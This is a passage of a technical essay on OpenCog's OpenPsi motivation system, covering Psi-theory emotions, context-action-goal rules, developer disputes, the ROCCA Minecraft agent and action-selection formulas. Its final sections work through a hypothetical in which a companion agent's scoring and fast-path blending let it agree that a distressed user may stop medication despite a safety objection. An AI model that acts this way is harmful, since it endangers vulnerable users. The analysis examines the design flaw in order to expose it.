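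Bach's fuller account of anger partly answers this objection. The agent perceives an obstacle, usually another agent, that has kept it from an important goal, and some of the goal's importance shifts to punishing the obstacle. If nothing in particular is to blame and the agent can think of no other way to reach the goal, it becomes sad. Its arousal then falls and its demand for affiliation rises, so it looks for support. Fear also has an object, an event that the agent expects and wants to avoid, whereas anxiety comes from general uncertainty and low competence. Bach calls emotions with such objects "directed affects".

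This is a more convincing theory of anger, but it changes the original idea. The agent can't represent a tendency to punish the other dog as a modulator value. It needs a belief about who caused what and a new goal, so the modulators supply only part of the emotion.

The 2026 design can't easily represent anger's combination of a high selection threshold and a low securing rate, because focus raises both the stability of goals and the demand for confidence. An agent can therefore be stubborn and careful, or flexible and careless, but no modulator setting makes it stubborn and careless. This limitation may not matter much for a meditation guide, since few people would want it to act angry.

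Goertzel and colleagues planned to give OpenCog agents rough versions of joy, curiosity, sadness, wonder and fear, but saw no need to simulate anger, jealousy or hatred. They thought a machine with humanlike emotions and superhuman power could be very dangerous, but they wanted enough overlap with human emotions for people and machines to empathize with each other.

### Feelings before an action, emotions after it

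Appraisal theories of emotion start with an event and how a person evaluates it. In Klaus Scherer's component process model, the person evaluates, among other things, whether the event is new, whether it helps or hinders their goals and whether they can cope with it. The results drive changes in the body, expression and feeling. Another well-known scheme, by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, sorts emotions by a series of questions. Pity, for example, is a negative reaction to an event that is bad for someone else.

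Bach classes both as mainly descriptive, because they list emotional states and their triggers without explaining how a system can have an emotion. This is a little unfair to Scherer, whose theory holds that evaluations cause the changes that make up the emotion. Appraisal theories can also distinguish emotions that modulators alone cannot. For example, pity for a stranger and disappointment for oneself might involve the same arousal and resolution level but differ in whose misfortune it is.

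Goertzel and colleagues therefore put the Ortony scheme on top of Psi theory. Psi's mechanisms already provide answers to two of the scheme's questions, whether the reaction is positive and whether events met the agent's expectations. An intelligent agent could answer the others, such as whether the event affects itself or somebody else, by ordinary reasoning. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel and colleagues report that they have also connected OpenPsi's model with Scherer's to guide the design of emotions for humanoid robots and avatars.

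Mikeda and Goertzel distinguish feelings from emotions by when they occur. A *feeling* comes before an action and is a readable name for the current configuration of needs and modulators. The agent expresses it as a set of weights, for example 0.7 for concern, 0.2 for urgency and 0.1 for curiosity. An *emotion* comes after the action and labels its outcome by whether it succeeded, who was responsible and which needs it affected. To produce the label, the agent compares the actual change in its needs with the change it expected.

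When the distressed student arrives, the agent's feeling is concern. It decides to empathize and then guide the student's breathing. Suppose it expected nurturing to rise by 0.2 and it rises by 0.3. The agent's emotion is then something like relief. It attributes the result to itself and becomes more likely to use the same approach in similar situations. If nurturing had risen by only 0.05, the action would have helped less than expected, and the agent should learn less from it, or learn caution.

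The 2026 definitions of "feeling" and "emotion" are odd by ordinary usage. Dread before an exam counts as a feeling but never as an emotion, and grief at an event the agent did nothing to cause fits neither category well. A feeling in the 2026 sense is roughly what Psi theory calls an emotion. An emotion in the 2026 sense resembles an appraisal combined with the older OpenCog design's pleasure signal, which also compares satisfaction with expectation.

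An emotion changes the agent's memory, habits and estimates, and through them its later behavior. A feeling is supposed to prepare the decision, but in the equations the needs and modulators do this, and the feeling has no influence. The functions for appraisal and for generating possible actions take the needs and modulators as inputs, and the blend of fast and slow preferences depends on them indirectly, but none of the three takes the feeling as an input. The agent would therefore choose the same actions if a programmer deleted the feeling stage.

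A named feeling is still useful as a readout, because a developer can read "concern" in a log more easily than a dozen numbers. But if the function that assigns the names were badly calibrated, the log might show "calm" while the modulators were at their extremes. Nothing in the agent's behavior would reveal the error, so a developer would have to compare the names with the underlying numbers.

### The dispute over OpenPsi's emotions

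In the 2018 thread that CICS-Oleg opened, Vepstas called OpenPsi "very naive" as a model of human psychology. Eight months later, Vepstas added that the code for updating the modulators had been "squonky" and that OpenPsi's concept of emotion was simply incorrect. Vepstas didn't argue the point there, but referred readers to a paper for a quick review and to the code for the robot character Eva for a more accurate description.

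The anger example gives this objection some support. If an emotion has to be about something, a set of modulator values isn't an emotion, however well it describes the agent's manner. Eva is a less persuasive alternative, because its program stores emotional state as facial expressions. Bach distinguishes having an emotion from behaving as if one had it. A robot that smiles on cue but perceives and plans as it did before is only behaving as if it had an emotion. OpenPsi's modulators, if they work as the designs describe, at least change how the agent thinks.

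Goertzel and colleagues concede in *OpenCog Hyperon* that this line of work is "in some ways crude and oversimplified". But they argue that it adequately explains how emotions connect with the rest of a mind, gives machines rough analogues of human emotions where designers want them, and offers a systematic way to think about machine emotions that differ from ours.

The claim about explanation needs the most evidence. The emotions that emerged in the simulations by Cai and colleagues can't provide it, because the model defines which states count as emotions. Studying people would be a stronger test. If the theory is right about anger, angry people should check their surroundings less often than anxious people and be slower to abandon a goal than people who are merely excited.

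Rough analogues are easier to defend, because a game dog that becomes hasty and single-minded when hungry is more believable than one that doesn't, whether or not its state counts as an emotion. The 2026 design may already include an unfamiliar emotion. When the agent receives the question about memory and sleep, it is highly aroused but also attends to fine detail, which is an unusual combination under Psi theory. Mikeda and Goertzel call this state engagement, the nearest human word for it.

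## Rules that link a context and an action to a goal

A hungry dog needs to know what brings food. Its urges and modulators don't contain that knowledge, so OpenPsi keeps it in *context-action-goal rules*, which OpenCog's code calls psi-rules. Each rule has the form

context and action → goal, with a truth value

This means that if the context holds and the agent performs the action, it will probably achieve the goal.

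Goertzel and colleagues use the example of Bob, who insists on obedience. The context "Bob told the agent to do X" and the action "do X" together imply the goal "please Bob", with strength and confidence both 0.9. X is a variable that stands for whatever Bob asked for, so the same rule covers building a tower and fetching a ball.

### One rule, part by part

In 2016 Vepstas posted a complete rule from OpenCog's chat system, which reads roughly as "If someone says 'I am an astronaut', and the topic is astronauts, and the agent asks 'What missions have you been on?', then the agent achieves its chat goal."

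The *implication* is the "if ... then" that holds the rule together. The action belongs to the "if" part, along with the context.

The *context* has two conditions, the words the agent has just heard and the current topic of conversation.

The *action* also has two parts. The agent asks its question, and it silently records "astronaut" as the speaker's job and as the topic.

The *goal* is called "AIML chat subsystem goal". AIML, the Artificial Intelligence Markup Language, is a format for writing chatbot replies, and this rule came from an AIML collection. If the other chat rules share this goal, as its name suggests, an urge to chat favors them all equally, and the choice among them depends mostly on their contexts.

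The *truth value* has a strength of 1 and a confidence of about 0.56. Taken literally, a strength of 1 means that the question about missions always achieves the chat goal. The strength is probably a default that came with the conversion from AIML, since it is unlikely that anyone tested the question enough to measure it.

### Instructions, plans and policies

A context-action-goal rule is a prediction, whereas a plain if-then rule, such as "if someone says hello, wave", is an instruction that a program carries out whenever the condition holds. When the dog is full, it can keep the rule that begging brings food but have no reason to beg. Because a prediction can be wrong, it makes sense to attach a truth value to it.

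A plan is a sequence in which each step creates the conditions for the next. The dog chose begging and eating separately, although together they looked like a plan. In the thread that CICS-Oleg opened, Vepstas wrote that OpenPsi "does not need to chain rules, merely to select a class of them". Suppose the food is behind a fence and the dog has to walk away from it to reach the gate. If no rule connects walking away with energy, the dog stays at the fence.

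A programmer can get around this by writing a sequence as one action. Vepstas gave the example of a robot that responds to a kind remark by raising its arm, waving and saying "you're welcome". The robot can talk while it moves, but it has to raise the arm before it waves. Vepstas concluded that the response must be one rule, because two or three separate rules would not preserve the order.

A learned policy, the usual product of reinforcement learning, maps each situation to an action. Training normally builds the goal into the policy, so a dog trained only to find food needs more training before it can seek company. A set of rules keeps the goals separate, so the dog can change its behavior without learning anything new when its urge for company becomes stronger than its urge for energy. But a person or a learning program has to supply the rules.

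### Which part is the action?

In June 2019 ferrouswheel was changing OpenPsi for a project and found that its rules were ambiguous, because each rule put the context and the action together inside an "and" link. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) explains that OpenCog distinguishes ordered links from unordered ones. "Cats eat mice" needs an ordered link, because reversing it changes the meaning. "And" is unordered, since "A and B" is logically the same as "B and A".

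The Atomspace can therefore return the rule for begging as "the owner is near and beg" or as "beg and the owner is near". A program needs a marker to tell which part is the action. OpenPsi recorded the context, action and goal of each rule in a private index, so other programs that read the Atomspace got what ferrouswheel called "a random mix of context and actions". The index also caused trouble when a program switched temporarily to another Atomspace, because the index didn't switch with it.

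The developers had known about this problem for three years. In the 2016 discussion, Goertzel suggested grouping the context clauses in one link and the action steps in another. Vepstas pointed out that the link around both groups would still be unordered. Geisweiller answered that a program could recognize the action by its link type. Vepstas thought this workable but inelegant, because the program would still have to inspect every item.

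The 2019 thread produced four proposals.

| Proposal | How a program would find the action | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered list | by its position | a list doesn't express the logical "and" that the reasoning system needs |
| Sequential "and" | by its position | the Atomspace rejected it, because the action had no truth value |
| "Do" link | by the link around it | OpenPsi would still have to take each rule apart on every pass |
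| Attached values | by labels stored with the rule | a program that creates a rule must also attach the labels |

Geisweiller objected to the list because he wanted Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), OpenCog's system for reasoning with uncertain statements, to work on the rules. PLN could then help with planning, but only if each rule was a meaningful logical statement. He proposed wrapping the action in a "do" link instead, following the notation that computer scientist Judea Pearl uses in his work on causation.

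Pearl's "do" notation would mark the action as something the agent intervenes to bring about, rather than something only observed. An agent choosing an action needs to know the effect of intervening. Suppose the dog wags its tail whenever it hears the can opener, and food follows nine times in ten. A program that only counted these events would give "wagging brings food" a strength of 0.9, but if the dog wagged its tail in a silent kitchen, it would probably get nothing. A "do" link alone wouldn't correct the 0.9, because the dog would still have to try wagging without the can opener.

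Geisweiller also wanted the rules to include time, because eating doesn't raise energy immediately. OpenCog's design already had a predictive implication for this purpose. Goertzel's example is that jumping off a cliff implies death within five seconds.

Belayneh, who maintained OpenPsi, explained that the private index saved time because OpenPsi would otherwise have to search for the parts of each rule on every pass. When he wrote the index, OpenCog's mechanism for attaching arbitrary values to atoms wasn't mature. By 2019 it was, so he proposed attaching the context, action and goal to the rule itself. This would work with any of the other formats and seems the most practical of the four proposals. The developers didn't agree on a format in the thread, which ended with Vepstas restating the original complaint.

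### Passing a match from the context to the action

The second fault concerns variables. In the rule "if person X is in view, greeting X serves the company goal", the context matches with X standing for Alice when she walks in. The action has to receive that match to greet the right person.

An ordinary Atomspace query can find a match and use it in a single step, but OpenPsi needs two, as the developer leungmanhin explained in ferrouswheel's thread. It first checks the contexts of all the rules so that it can weight the rules and pick one, and then runs the chosen action. It therefore has to store the match from the first step, such as "X is Alice", for the action to use.

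The developers disagreed about how OpenPsi handled variables in a rule's context. ferrouswheel believed that a context could contain variables but that the rule's action couldn't refer to them, and called this "a somewhat severe limitation". Vepstas thought OpenPsi would "probably generate garbage" from a context with variables. Belayneh replied that OpenPsi stored the match in a cache.

The test supplied with the code could not have settled the question, because its context used variables called x2 and z2 while its action used an unrelated variable called abc, so no match could pass from the context to the action. The test also listed a constant among its variables, which Vepstas said made no sense. ferrouswheel had noticed that the test looked odd but chose to assume it meant something "until I discover it doesn't".

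Geisweiller suggested a type of implication that declares its variables once for the whole rule, which makes it clear that X in the context and X in the action are the same variable. Belayneh pointed out that this implication doesn't store the match, so OpenPsi would still need the extra code.

Without working variables, a dog that knows fifty people needs fifty greeting rules. Each rule has its own truth value, so what the dog learns from greeting Alice doesn't affect its estimate for Bob, and the dog has no rule for greeting a stranger.

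A related problem is making several rules refer to the same object. To fetch a stick, the dog has to find a stick, pick up that same stick and bring it back. In the 2018 thread, Vepstas said that OpenPsi could not yet connect variables from one rule to the next, and called this "a hard problem". Geisweiller thought that OpenCog's general rule engine, which runs PLN, could handle it.

### Barking in two contexts

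The third fault is an assumption about side effects in OpenPsi's README file. According to the file, if several rules have the same action but different goals, those goals are related, and performing the action should achieve all of them, whichever rule OpenPsi selected. In *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect*, ferrouswheel (2019) objected that the same action can affect goals very differently in different contexts.

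Suppose the dog has two rules about barking. If a stranger is in view, barking serves the certainty goal, because the stranger explains themselves or leaves. If the owner is awake and holding a ball, barking serves the company goal, because the owner throws it. A stranger passes the window while the owner is asleep. The dog barks and the stranger leaves, which serves the certainty goal. But the owner wakes up annoyed and shuts the dog outside, whereas by the README's assumption the dog should also have achieved its company goal.

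If a program raised the dog's level of company based on this assumption, the dog's urge for company would fall just as the dog lost company. The dog would then have less reason to seek out its owner.

The assumption is reasonable when the contexts of both rules hold. If the owner was awake with the ball when the stranger passed, one bark might well serve both goals. The obvious correction is to count a goal as served only if the context of its own rule holds. Barking then gets no false credit when the owner is asleep, but the dog still doesn't know that barking does harm in that case. To know that, it needs another rule, such as one linking barking beside a sleeper to a loss of company.

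ferrouswheel asked whether the assumption was fundamental to Psi theory or a convenience for some particular use. Another developer replied, "Don't say 'Psi theory'", and repeated the complaint from 2018 that OpenPsi mixed two separate things. The reply didn't defend the assumption or explain its origin. Psi theory is an unlikely source, because a step in one of Dörner's plans includes the situation in which the agent acts.

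### Where did the rules come from?

An agent can learn by adjusting the truth value of a rule it already has or by discovering a new combination of context, action and goal. Discovering a new combination is much harder because there are so many possibilities.

OpenCog's design includes both. In the example of Bob, Goertzel and colleagues propose that the agent check the rule against remembered occasions on which Bob gave an instruction. It could also use inference. If it had little experience with Bob, it could reason by analogy from similar people, or use what Bob has said about himself if he tends to describe himself accurately.

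Finding a new action may require searching through possible programs. Goertzel and colleagues suggest two methods for this search. Hillclimbing makes small changes to a program and keeps those that help, while MOSES, an evolutionary method, builds new programs from the more successful ones. An inexperienced agent that wanted to build a pyramid from blocks might try many partly random procedures until one worked. A more experienced agent could infer from structures it had built before that it should start with the base and make each layer slightly smaller.

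Goertzel also recommends teaching through a combination of imitation, reinforcement and correction. A teacher might show the dog how to fetch, reward it for bringing the stick and correct it when it runs off with the stick.

People wrote the rules that ran on OpenCog's robots in 2016. The chat system had almost 200,000 AIML rules like the astronaut one, and programmers had coded the robot's movements. Vepstas complained that even "if you haven't done X for roughly 10 seconds, do Y" required a tortuous calculation with random numbers and subtracted times. Such rules ran, but Vepstas wanted a form that PLN or other reasoning systems could interpret.

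Vepstas also wanted the robot to learn new sequences of actions from what had gone well, and considered evolving the rules through mutation and crossover. Geisweiller expected PLN, MOSES and OpenCog's pattern miner, a program that looks for recurring structures, to do this eventually, but wrote "We're not there yet". Vepstas replied that they were "definitely there", meaning that the robot already used compound actions and needed a good way of representing them, though he didn't claim that it had learned them.

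One of his questions, whether a robot should wave hello while brandishing a knife, shows why the representation matters for learning. Waving and holding a knife may each be harmless, but the combination is alarming. Geisweiller answered that PLN could estimate the danger if it had rules about waving knives, though this too was future work. If the robot's action is just a call to program code, PLN can't infer that the action involves moving the hand that holds the knife.

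By 2018 Ghost, OpenCog's system for scripted conversation, was also generating OpenPsi rules. It generated them automatically from scripts, but the knowledge in them still came from the people who wrote the scripts. On the robots, OpenPsi therefore chose among rules that people had supplied, and learning new rules remained a plan.

### ROCCA, an agent that learned its rules

An OpenCog agent did later learn rules of this kind. Geisweiller and Yusuf (2023), in *Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent*, describe ROCCA, which they tested in the game Minecraft. It uses a simplified OpenPsi without urges or modulators, and pursues the same goal on every cycle, which is to gain a reward within a set time. Its rules also contain a time delay:

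context and action → goal after T steps, with a truth value

In the experiment, ROCCA had to collect diamonds from a locked house, which meant finding the key somewhere near the house and unlocking the door. Geisweiller and Yusuf made this easier by supplying high-level actions and observations, such as "go to the key" and "holding the key". ROCCA therefore only had to learn which actions to take and in what order, not how to walk or recognize a door.

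ROCCA acted at random for the first fifty cycles and recorded what happened. It then spent a few hours learning before it acted for another fifty cycles. Random action is slow, but it reduces the can opener problem because the agent sometimes tries an action without its usual accompaniment.

During learning, the pattern miner searched the record for regularities. For example, it could generalize from "going right leads to the right square" and "going left leads to the left square" to "going in direction x leads to square x". According to OpenCog's description of the project, the miner does most of ROCCA's learning in practice.

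It finds rules with one action efficiently, but not rules with longer sequences. With ten possible actions there are 100 sequences of two actions and 1,000 sequences of three, and the agent may need to see a sequence several times before it can trust the result. A faster computer doesn't solve this, because each observation takes time in the game. Some useful sequences may never occur by chance.

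ROCCA therefore uses PLN to join short rules into longer ones. The table follows one such plan.

| Context | Actions | Result | Delay | Strength | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outside the house | go to the key | outside, holding the key | 1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| outside, holding the key | go to the house | inside the house | 1 | 0.833 | 0.007 |
| outside the house | go to the key, then the house | inside the house | 2 | 0.833 | 0.007 |
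| outside the house | go to the key, then the house, then the diamond | reward | 3 | 0.833 | 0.005 |

The result of the first rule is the context of the second, so PLN can combine them into the third. OpenPsi's rule selector did not chain rules this way. The strength of 0.833 matches five successes in six attempts, and the confidences are tiny because ROCCA had few observations. When ROCCA chooses a plan with several actions, it performs only the first and then chooses again, so it can change its plan if something goes wrong.

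ROCCA chooses actions by Thompson sampling, which takes the uncertainty of each estimate into account. It draws a plausible success rate for each action at random and performs the action with the highest draw. Geisweiller and Yusuf compare one action with a strength of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9 to another with a strength of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.1. In their illustration, these confidences correspond to 900 observations and about 11. The second action has the higher strength, but its true success rate could easily be below 0.6, so ROCCA would choose the first action about a quarter of the time. As ROCCA gathers evidence, the ranges of plausible success rates narrow and it explores less.

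ROCCA's total reward was about 5 in the first fifty cycles and two to four times that in the second fifty, depending on the random seed and other settings. Geisweiller and Yusuf call these results preliminary and warn that such a simple environment may not indicate how ROCCA performs elsewhere. The improvement is good evidence that ROCCA learned something useful, but random behavior is easy to beat. A much simpler program that remembered which three actions had led to a diamond might have done equally well. ROCCA's planning also slows as it accumulates rules, which would matter in a system with 200,000 of them.

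## How a goal and an action are chosen

ROCCA pursues the same reward on every cycle, so it only has to choose an action. The virtual dog also has to choose a goal, because it can be hungry and lonely at the same time, and the quickest way to get food may take it away from its owner.

Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, argues for separating the choice of a goal from the choice of an action. Every agent has some method of choosing actions for a single goal, but researchers have thought much less about how an agent should choose between goals that interfere with each other. The term "action selection" can be confusing because Humphrys uses it for the choice between goals, while OpenCog's developers use it for the choice of an action.

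*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) separates choosing a goal from choosing an action. The system focuses on a goal by raising the short-term importance of the atom that represents it. It then picks a procedure at random, with probabilities that depend on its context-action-goal rules. Importance spreads between connected atoms, so the sight of the bowl could turn the dog's attention to food before its energy had changed.

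The rule selector that OpenPsi's developers described in 2019 chooses a goal and an action in one step, by selecting a rule. Each rule's weight depends partly on the urge behind its goal, and the agent pursues the goal that the selected rule serves.

### Weighting the rules

In ferrouswheel's thread on the rule format, leungmanhin said that OpenPsi's selector first tests every rule's context. It then weights each rule by the result of that test, the rule's truth value, its short-term importance and the urges of the goals it could satisfy. Rules with higher weights are more likely to run.

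The developer named these inputs but gave no formula for combining them. A product is the simplest illustration:

weight = context × strength × importance × urge

chance of running = weight ÷ sum of all the weights

The context counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose all the rules have an importance of 1, the dog's urge for energy is 0.7 and its urge for company is 0.4.

| Rule | Context | Strength | Urge | Weight | Chance |
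|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 66% |
| approach owner | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 34% |
| sleep | 0 | any | any | 0 | 0% |

If the urge for company doubles to 0.8, the weight of approaching the owner doubles to 0.64, and the chance of eating falls to just under 50%. If the urge for energy instead rises to 1, its maximum, the weight of eating becomes 0.9 and its chance rises to 74%.

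A product makes sense because a rule gets zero weight if any factor is zero. If the selector added strength and urge instead, eating would keep a weight of 0.9 when the dog had no urge for energy, and a full dog would go on eating. But zero importance shouldn't be enough to exclude a rule. If the attention system has lowered the importance of the rule for leaving a burning kitchen to zero, the dog will never leave, however strong its urge to avoid injury. Giving every rule a small minimum importance would prevent this.

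The draw also depends only on the rules' relative weights. A rule with a weight of 0.01 runs every time if every other rule has a weight of zero, so a contented dog will keep doing unimportant things unless a programmer adds a rule for resting or a minimum weight.

This matters more when contexts can be partly true. In 2016 Vepstas asked how to combine partly true conditions, and Goertzel answered that PLN had a rough rule for it. Vepstas then gave the example of a robot that should turn right even if its speech recognizer produced "gargle blarb turn right". If the garbled sentence counts as a context of 0.5, the command keeps half its usual weight, and the robot turns right if no other rule fits. But it would also turn right on hearing "please never turn right" if the matching rule only counted words. Geisweiller and Yusuf kept to yes-or-no contexts in ROCCA, although they thought probabilities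 would be better.

Testing every context is also the slow part. Vepstas reported 15 minutes for almost 200,000 rules, or about 4.5 milliseconds per rule, so a selector that first cut the list to 200 would need about a second. Goertzel suggested starting with the condition that is least often true. For example, a search of a large collection for documents containing "Belayneh", "Hong Kong" and "software" should begin with "Belayneh", because that leaves the fewest documents to check. However, a rare condition may take longer to test than a common one.

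Even a correct test result can go out of date before the action runs. In the same discussion, Geisweiller compared relying on the result to a leap of faith, and added that people often do this too.

### What happens when one step makes both choices

Suppose a programmer gives the dog ten actions for seeking company, such as approaching, fetching and rolling over, each with a weight of 0.32. Their total weight is 3.2, so the chance of eating drops from 66% to 16%, although the dog is as hungry as before. How often the dog eats therefore depends on how many actions the programmer wrote. If the dog chose its goal first, in proportion to its urges, it would choose energy 64% of the time, however many actions it had.

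Choosing the goal first also has a drawback, because it ignores what an action contributes to other goals. Suppose the dog can follow its owner to the kitchen, which has a strength of 0.6 for both energy and company. If the selector adds up the contributions to both goals, this action gets a weight of 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66, slightly more than eating. If the dog had already settled on energy, the selector would compare only the strengths for energy, 0.9 for eating and 0.6 for following the owner, and the dog would usually eat alone.

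It would probably be better to score each action once, on all the goals it serves, and to prevent near-duplicate actions from multiplying a goal's share. The 2019 account mentions the urges of several goals but doesn't explain how OpenPsi combined them. Adding the urges together would also repeat the README's mistake about barking, unless the selector checked the context separately for each goal.

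### One rule at a time

In CICS-Oleg's thread, Vepstas gave two examples of competing demands. A robot can easily rub its belly while standing on one leg, because the two tasks use different parts of the body, but it can't scratch its knee while raising its hand.

A selector that runs one rule at a time avoids conflicts between actions, but it also can't combine compatible ones. The dog can't wag its tail at its owner while walking to the bowl unless someone has written that combination as a single action. To run two rules together, OpenPsi would need information about what each action requires, which a context-action-goal rule doesn't include.

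A programmer could list the conflicting pairs by hand, but 200 actions make 19,900 pairs, and whether a pair conflicts can depend on the situation. Someone with two free hands can raise one and scratch a knee with the other, but not while carrying a cup of tea. A list of the body parts each action uses is shorter and catches most of these conflicts. It would miss Vepstas's robot with the knife, where holding and waving are dangerous together because the same hand can do both.

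Taking turns doesn't help when one action undoes the other. Suppose the bowl is ten steps to the left, the owner is ten steps to the right, and the dog chooses again after every step. With the chances in the table, it will almost certainly reach the bowl first, but take about 31 steps on average instead of ten. The chance that it walks straight there is under 2%.

Humphrys argues that control should switch for a reason, but the dog in this example turns around because of a random number. A selection threshold, which is a modulator, would keep it on course, but the developer's list of what determines the weight did not include modulators.

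Humphrys also discusses the "psycho-hydraulic" model of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, in which the pressure behind a behavior grows until the animal performs it, even when doing so is pointless. The researcher Tyrrell regards such "vacuum activity" as a flaw in any selection scheme. The product formula avoids it because a false context makes the weight zero, however strong the urge is. For example, "sleep" has a weight of zero for a very tired dog in an unsuitable place.

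Another limitation is that OpenPsi didn't chain rules into plans, although OpenCog's README calls this half of it an "action-selection and planning system". On a mailing list, Nil Geisweiller (2019) likewise described OpenPsi as a way to fulfill urges and create plans, then said it *could* use the general rule engine to build them. Vepstas was less hopeful about that engine, because the number of possible sequences explodes as they get longer.

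Suppose the dog stuck at the fence planned to walk to the gate, go through to the bowl and eat. If each step works nine times in ten, the whole plan has a strength of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 and a weight of 0.51, above the 0.32 for approaching the owner.

In Goertzel's design, another process learns the plan and stores it as a single procedure, which the selector can treat like any other action. But a dog that carries out the whole procedure without checking its surroundings will walk into the gate if somebody shuts it. ROCCA avoids this by choosing again after each step. If each choice is a weighted draw, however, the dog will waver again. Its chance of picking the plan is 61% at first, 64% at the gate and 66% at the bowl, so it completes all three steps without a detour only 26% of the time.

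### Three alternatives to the weighted draw

The table shows how the dog would behave with other methods, using the same strengths and urges.

| Method | What the dog does | Effect of having little evidence | Looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted draw | eats 66% of the time | none, in the formula above | no |
| Maximum | always eats | none | no |
| Thompson sampling | always eats, if it has tested both rules well | more experiments | only if another part supplies plans |
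| Goal-oriented action planning | carries out the cheapest plan for its goal | none, in the basic form | yes |

Always choosing the strongest motive is the selection method closest to Psi theory. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) defines a motive as a need combined with an action plan, and its agents adopt the strongest one. A motive's strength depends on the need, the plan's chance of success, its urgency and the agent's general competence. The paper warns of "motive fluttering", in which an agent cycles from one motive to the next as their strengths change.

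With this method, the dog eats until its urge for energy falls to about 0.36, when eating and approaching its owner have equal weight. It then sets off toward the owner, gets a little hungrier and turns back. The dog wavers like this only near a tie, whereas with the weighted draw it wavers even when one option is twice as good as the other.

The main reason to pick rules by weighted draw is that it allows exploration. A dog that always picks the highest-weighted rule may never discover that a neglected rule works better than it expects. But the draw is a strange solution if rule selection is "a classic optimization problem", as a developer in ferrouswheel's other thread called it, since it picks the lower-weighted rule a third of the time.

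Thompson sampling explores more sensibly. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, describe it as sampling from the agent's beliefs about which action is best. If an action has a 30% chance of being best, given the evidence, the agent performs it 30% of the time. They argue that this may be a principled method as well as a useful rule of thumb.

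Suppose begging has brought food in 60% of attempts and digging in 70%. If the dog has tried each ten times, Thompson sampling makes it beg about a third of the time, because begging may still turn out to be better. After a thousand attempts at each, it begs less than once in 100,000 choices. The weighted draw makes it beg 46% of the time in both cases, so the dog keeps begging often even after it has strong evidence that digging works better.

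ROCCA has a single goal, so it can take the action with the highest sampled success rate. A dog with several demands would also have to multiply each sample by the urge of the demand it serves. With an urge of 0.4, approaching the owner could score at most 0.4, because a success rate can't exceed 1. A well-tested rule for eating scores about 0.63 every time, so the dog eats until its urge for energy drops. Once the agent has enough evidence, Thompson sampling therefore behaves like picking the maximum, and it also switches back and forth between actions whose scores are nearly tied.

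Geisweiller and Yusuf describe it on ROCCA's project page as a "more rational" replacement for OpenPsi's draw. Geisweiller pointed out in 2019 that OpenCog's rule engine already used it to choose inference steps. ferrouswheel liked the idea of running OpenPsi on that engine but thought this was too big a task for the project at hand.

Goal-oriented action planning comes from the games industry. For each action, a programmer lists what must be true beforehand, what becomes true afterward and the action's numerical weight. The program then searches for the sequence with the lowest total weight that leads from the present situation to the goal. If walking around through the gate has a weight of 10 and jumping the fence has a weight of 15, the dog walks around.

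One of the names Belayneh proposed for the rule selector in 2018 was "goap", after this technique. The name would have caused new confusion, because the technique mainly chains actions and OpenPsi didn't do that. The two would complement each other well, since a planner needs a goal to plan for and urges can select one.

### The 2026 score and its veto

Mikeda and Goertzel's design for conversational agents drops the single weight. The agent first assembles a list of candidate actions, such as empathizing or asking for clarification. They come from stored schemas, memory, a language model's suggestions and PLN, which reasons backward from a goal to actions that could achieve it. This gives the design a source of plans that the 2019 selector lacked, but Mikeda and Goertzel explain what the step should produce more clearly than how to produce it.

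Each candidate a then gets a score:

score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (∏ⱼ Cᵢⱼ)^(1/pᵢ) × ∏ₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of goal i. Each C is a *consideration*, a number from 0 to 1 that rates how well the action does in one respect that matters to the goal. pᵢ is the number of considerations for goal i, so the middle term is the geometric mean of the considerations. Each D is a *discouragement*, which represents an objection to the action and is also a number from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies these parts for each goal and adds the results.

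The geometric mean penalizes uneven scores. Two considerations scored 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5. Mikeda and Goertzel say that using the geometric mean prevents strength in one dimension from masking failure in another, and that the discouragements give serious objections, especially about legitimacy or safety, "veto-like force".

Both statements are true within a single goal, but not after summing over the goals. Suppose a distressed user asks CompanionAgent to agree that they can stop taking their medication. The agent can agree or set a boundary. Agreeing is kind and friendly but completely unacceptable under legitimacy, so it has a discouragement of 1 there. "Merit" in the table is the geometric mean of the considerations.

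| Goal | Weight | Agree: merit | Agree: discouragement | Agree: contribution | Boundary: merit | Boundary: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurturing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Affinity | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Legitimacy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | | 0.59 | | 0.55 |

The agent agrees even though the objection is as strong as the formula allows. A discouragement can remove only what its own goal would have contributed, here 0.15. The agent sets the boundary instead only if legitimacy has more than about a third of the total weight, so the objection is not an automatic veto.

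A programmer could restore the veto by entering the same objection under every goal, which the formula allows. A simpler fix is to multiply the whole sum by (1 − D) for any objection about legitimacy or safety, so that agreeing scores zero when D is 1, whatever the weights are. But one false alarm can then block a harmless action, so the agent needs a good estimate of D.

### A veto that the fast path can ignore

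Repairing the score would still leave a gap, because the discouragements affect only the slow preference. The fast one comes from the most pressing need "with minimal deliberation", and the agent blends the two:

preference = λ × fast preference + (1 − λ) × slow preference

λ = σ(α × urgency + β × arousal − γ × need for careful thought)

σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants that a designer has to choose. Ambiguity, uncertainty and risks to legitimacy all raise the need for careful thought, which shifts weight to the slow path.

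Suppose the repaired slow path gives agreeing a preference of 0 and the boundary a preference of 1, while the fast path, based only on comfort, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Urgency is 0.9, arousal and the need for careful thought are both 1.0, and all three constants are 1, so λ, the fast path's weight, is 0.71. Agreeing scores 0.64 and the boundary 0.36, so the agent again agrees.

Raising γ to 2 lowers λ to 0.475, and the boundary wins by 0.57 to 0.43. But arousal is the sum of the urges, so it can exceed 1, and the objection counts for less as the user becomes more upset. If a user with several troubles at once pushes arousal to 2.0, λ returns to 0.71 and the agent agrees.

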